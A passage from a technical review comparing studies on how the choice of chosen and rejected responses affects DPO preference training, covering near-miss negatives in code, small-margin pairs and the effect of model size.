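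The training losses suggest why both extremes did worse. Pairing the best response with the worst produced the lowest loss but not the best answers, which points to overfitting. When the two responses had similar scores, the loss barely moved. No pairing made any of the models worse than before DPO.

The exact position of the rejected response may not matter much. To save compute, Xiao and colleagues used the worst of five random samples as the rejected response, calling this a good substitute for a response two standard deviations below the mean. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but the rule still worked well. It gave a win rate of 49.1% when the best response was chosen from 400 samples, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best and worst of all 400. This was only slightly better than the simplest procedure, pairing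 the best and worst of five samples, for which Meng and colleagues had reported 48.2%.

These narrow pairs also had unreliable labels. A reward model can easily misrank two good responses, and even when it ranks them correctly, DPO trains the policy away from a good response.

### Near misses with verified labels

Unreliable labels can't explain the results that Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, because every rejected response in their main experiment was a program that failed at least one test. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. Each model first imitated correct solutions from GPT-4o, then went through DPO on about 24,000 new problems, with a correct GPT-4o solution as the chosen response. They varied only the source of the rejected programs.

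The table shows the percentage of sampled programs that passed all tests on 5,000 new problems. "Imitation only" means the student kept imitating the chosen solutions and was never trained on rejected ones.

| Student | Imitation only | Rejects from the student after imitation | Rejects from the original model | Rejects from the best smaller Qwen2.5 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
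| 14B | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 67.5 |

For the three smaller students, training against their own mistakes was worse than training without rejected responses. Training against smaller models' mistakes helped every student. For the 14-billion-parameter student, replacing more of the rejected responses from its original version with ones from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model steadily raised its score, from 59.73% with none replaced to 63.28% with all replaced. Results in mathematics were similar, although less consistent on the small set of competition problems.

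Cai and colleagues give an example of why a near miss can be a poor negative. The task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number contrasts clearly with the right one. Another program returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, so it is wrong only when every number is below zero. Most of this program is correct, and making it less probable can also make the correct parts less probable.

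If this is right, the worst negatives should be those to which the student already assigns a high probability. For every student, sources whose programs were more probable before DPO gave worse results. But each correlation rests on only five to eight sources, which also differed in other ways. For a better test, the researchers sampled eight programs per problem from the same source and used either a less probable or a more probable one as the negative. The two choices passed the same share of tests and were nearly the same length. The less probable programs gave better results for every source. The largest difference was 63.14% against 61.88%, for a source with 1.5 billion parameters.

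Another test makes it doubtful that the students learned much from specific mistakes. Cai and colleagues gave each problem a rejected program written for a different problem. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 61.97%, compared with 62.63% for matching programs and 60.92% for meaningless text of the same length. More than half of the gain over imitation remained when the rejected program was unrelated to the problem. Even shuffling the words of these unrelated programs gave 61.65%. The student may have learned to avoid general habits of weak programmers, which is useful but doesn't require spotting subtle errors.

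### Evidence in favour of close pairs

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend roughly the opposite of Selective DPO. They computed the margin on every pair in a dataset with a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO. They then trained a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on the tenth of the pairs with the smallest margins. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

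| Dataset | All pairs | Random tenth | Smallest margins | Selective DPO, limited to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 17.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 16.7 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 18.1 |

The small-margin pairs beat a random tenth by only about a point on each of the four datasets. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 18% is uncertain by nearly 3 points in either direction, so the consistency across datasets is more persuasive than any single result. The comparison with Selective DPO isn't very informative, because Gao and colleagues kept half of UltraFeedback and found that keeping too few easy pairs also hurts. Qi and colleagues also say that method uses reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues ranked pairs by their loss.

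A margin near zero doesn't make a pair useful if its label is close to random. This limits the theoretical argument for using close pairs, which is that they have the largest weights in the DPO loss and the most uncertain outcomes.

Qi and colleagues also rank margins from lowest to highest, so their method selects pairs with the most negative margins before those with margins near zero. If at least a tenth of the pairs have negative margins, the first model disagrees with the label on every selected pair, often by a lot. In *Secrets of RLHF*, reward models trained on pairs like these did worse than guessing. Such pairs could be valuable in better-labelled data, where the model might be wrong more often than the label.

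Qi and colleagues used the same selection to train reward models, which carry no risk of displacement. On RewardBench's difficult chat pairs, the model trained on the selected Skywork data was 77.9% accurate, compared with 64.3% for a model trained on a random tenth of the data and 68.9% for one trained on all of it. But on reasoning, its accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 83.5% for the model trained on all the data. Selecting by margin helped the reward model judge subtle differences in chat but left out much of the data it needed to judge them in reasoning.

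Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that close pairs are bad for DPO but want to use them in another way. They define difficulty by the difference between the ratings that language models gave the two responses. When they trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, the win rate fell as the ratings got closer. Their method, MixDPO, starts with DPO on the pairs with clear differences, from the widest gap to the narrowest. It then switches to ordinary imitation of the chosen response for pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5. In UltraFeedback, that was 7,387 pairs, or about 12% of the data.

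Imitation raises the probability of the chosen response directly, so it avoids displacement. Pang and colleagues report that continuing with imitation worked better than discarding the close pairs, and that MixDPO did better than DPO on three benchmarks, especially on length-controlled win rate. But imitation ignores the rejected response, so these results support keeping the good responses in close pairs and give no evidence that a model can learn from comparing the two responses.

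### How much the chosen response matters

Cai and colleagues report that *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, by Pan and colleagues, found that the quality of the chosen response often matters more than its contrast with the rejected one. This fits the results of Xiao and colleagues, where win rates rose with the score of the chosen response as long as the rejected one stayed two standard deviations below the mean.

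The contrast between chosen and rejected responses still has some value of its own. Cai and colleagues also cite *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which Geng and colleagues (2025) found that pairs from weaker models can improve a stronger one. If the stronger model could already write better answers than the chosen ones, imitating them wouldn't explain the improvement, and the model must have learned something from the difference between the two responses. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, further imitation raised the 14-billion-parameter student's score by only 0.7 points, while adding the best rejected responses raised it by another 2.4.

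### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from studies defining "close" or "difficult" differently. Suppose the chosen response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the models used for selection can answer the question correctly. Two possible negatives would probably score as follows on the different measures.

| Measure | "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | "Canberra is Australia's capital city" |
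|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal states (Razin and colleagues) | Very similar | Less similar |
| Loss after DPO on other pairs (Gao and colleagues) | Easy | Difficult |
| Gap in reward or rating (Xiao and colleagues; Pang and colleagues) | Wide | Narrow |
| Margin of a model already trained with DPO (Qi and colleagues) | Wide | Narrow or negative |

Only the first measure would flag the hard negative, while the others would flag the false negative. The experiments that used those other measures therefore mostly concern pairs with no clear winner or a disputed label. These experiments give good reasons to exclude such pairs from DPO, but they don't show that a response with one verified error is a bad negative.

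The two sentences in the Sydney pair begin with the same five words, whose probabilities cancel in the DPO loss. DPO therefore compares only "Canberra" with "Sydney", much as in the one-word experiments with "No" and "Never". Whether this does harm depends on which other words gain probability from the difference between the two city names. The experiments on verified programs are closer to this case than those that rely on ratings, and they suggest a real risk when the model being trained already assigns the wrong answer a high probability.

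That risk seems to shrink as models grow. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, a 7-billion-parameter student trained against its own mistakes scored 3.6 points lower than with imitation alone. The gap fell to 2.7 points at 14 billion parameters and 1.4 at 32 billion, and disappeared at 72 billion. Gao and colleagues found the same tendency using a different measure of difficulty. Neither study tested a model larger than 72 billion parameters, and at that size mistakes from smaller models were still better negatives than the student's own.

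The evaluations also differ. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge compares general answers and may reward tone and completeness, which a model can learn from pairs with wide gaps. A program, by contrast, either passes its tests or fails. Even scores on the same benchmark aren't always comparable. Gao and colleagues quote a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% for Llama 3 8B after ordinary DPO, but Pang and colleagues tested what appears to be the same released model and got 9.4%.

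The way a model generates its answers can reverse the ranking of two training methods. When Cai and colleagues sampled programs at random, the 14-billion-parameter student trained against its own mistakes solved 58.2% of problems, compared with 60.9% for the student trained by imitation alone. When the students always took the most probable next token, the first solved 63.3% and the second 62.5%. The ranking didn't reverse at 7 or 32 billion parameters. At 14 billion, training on near misses had apparently preserved or improved the most probable program while moving probability from other correct programs to wrong ones.
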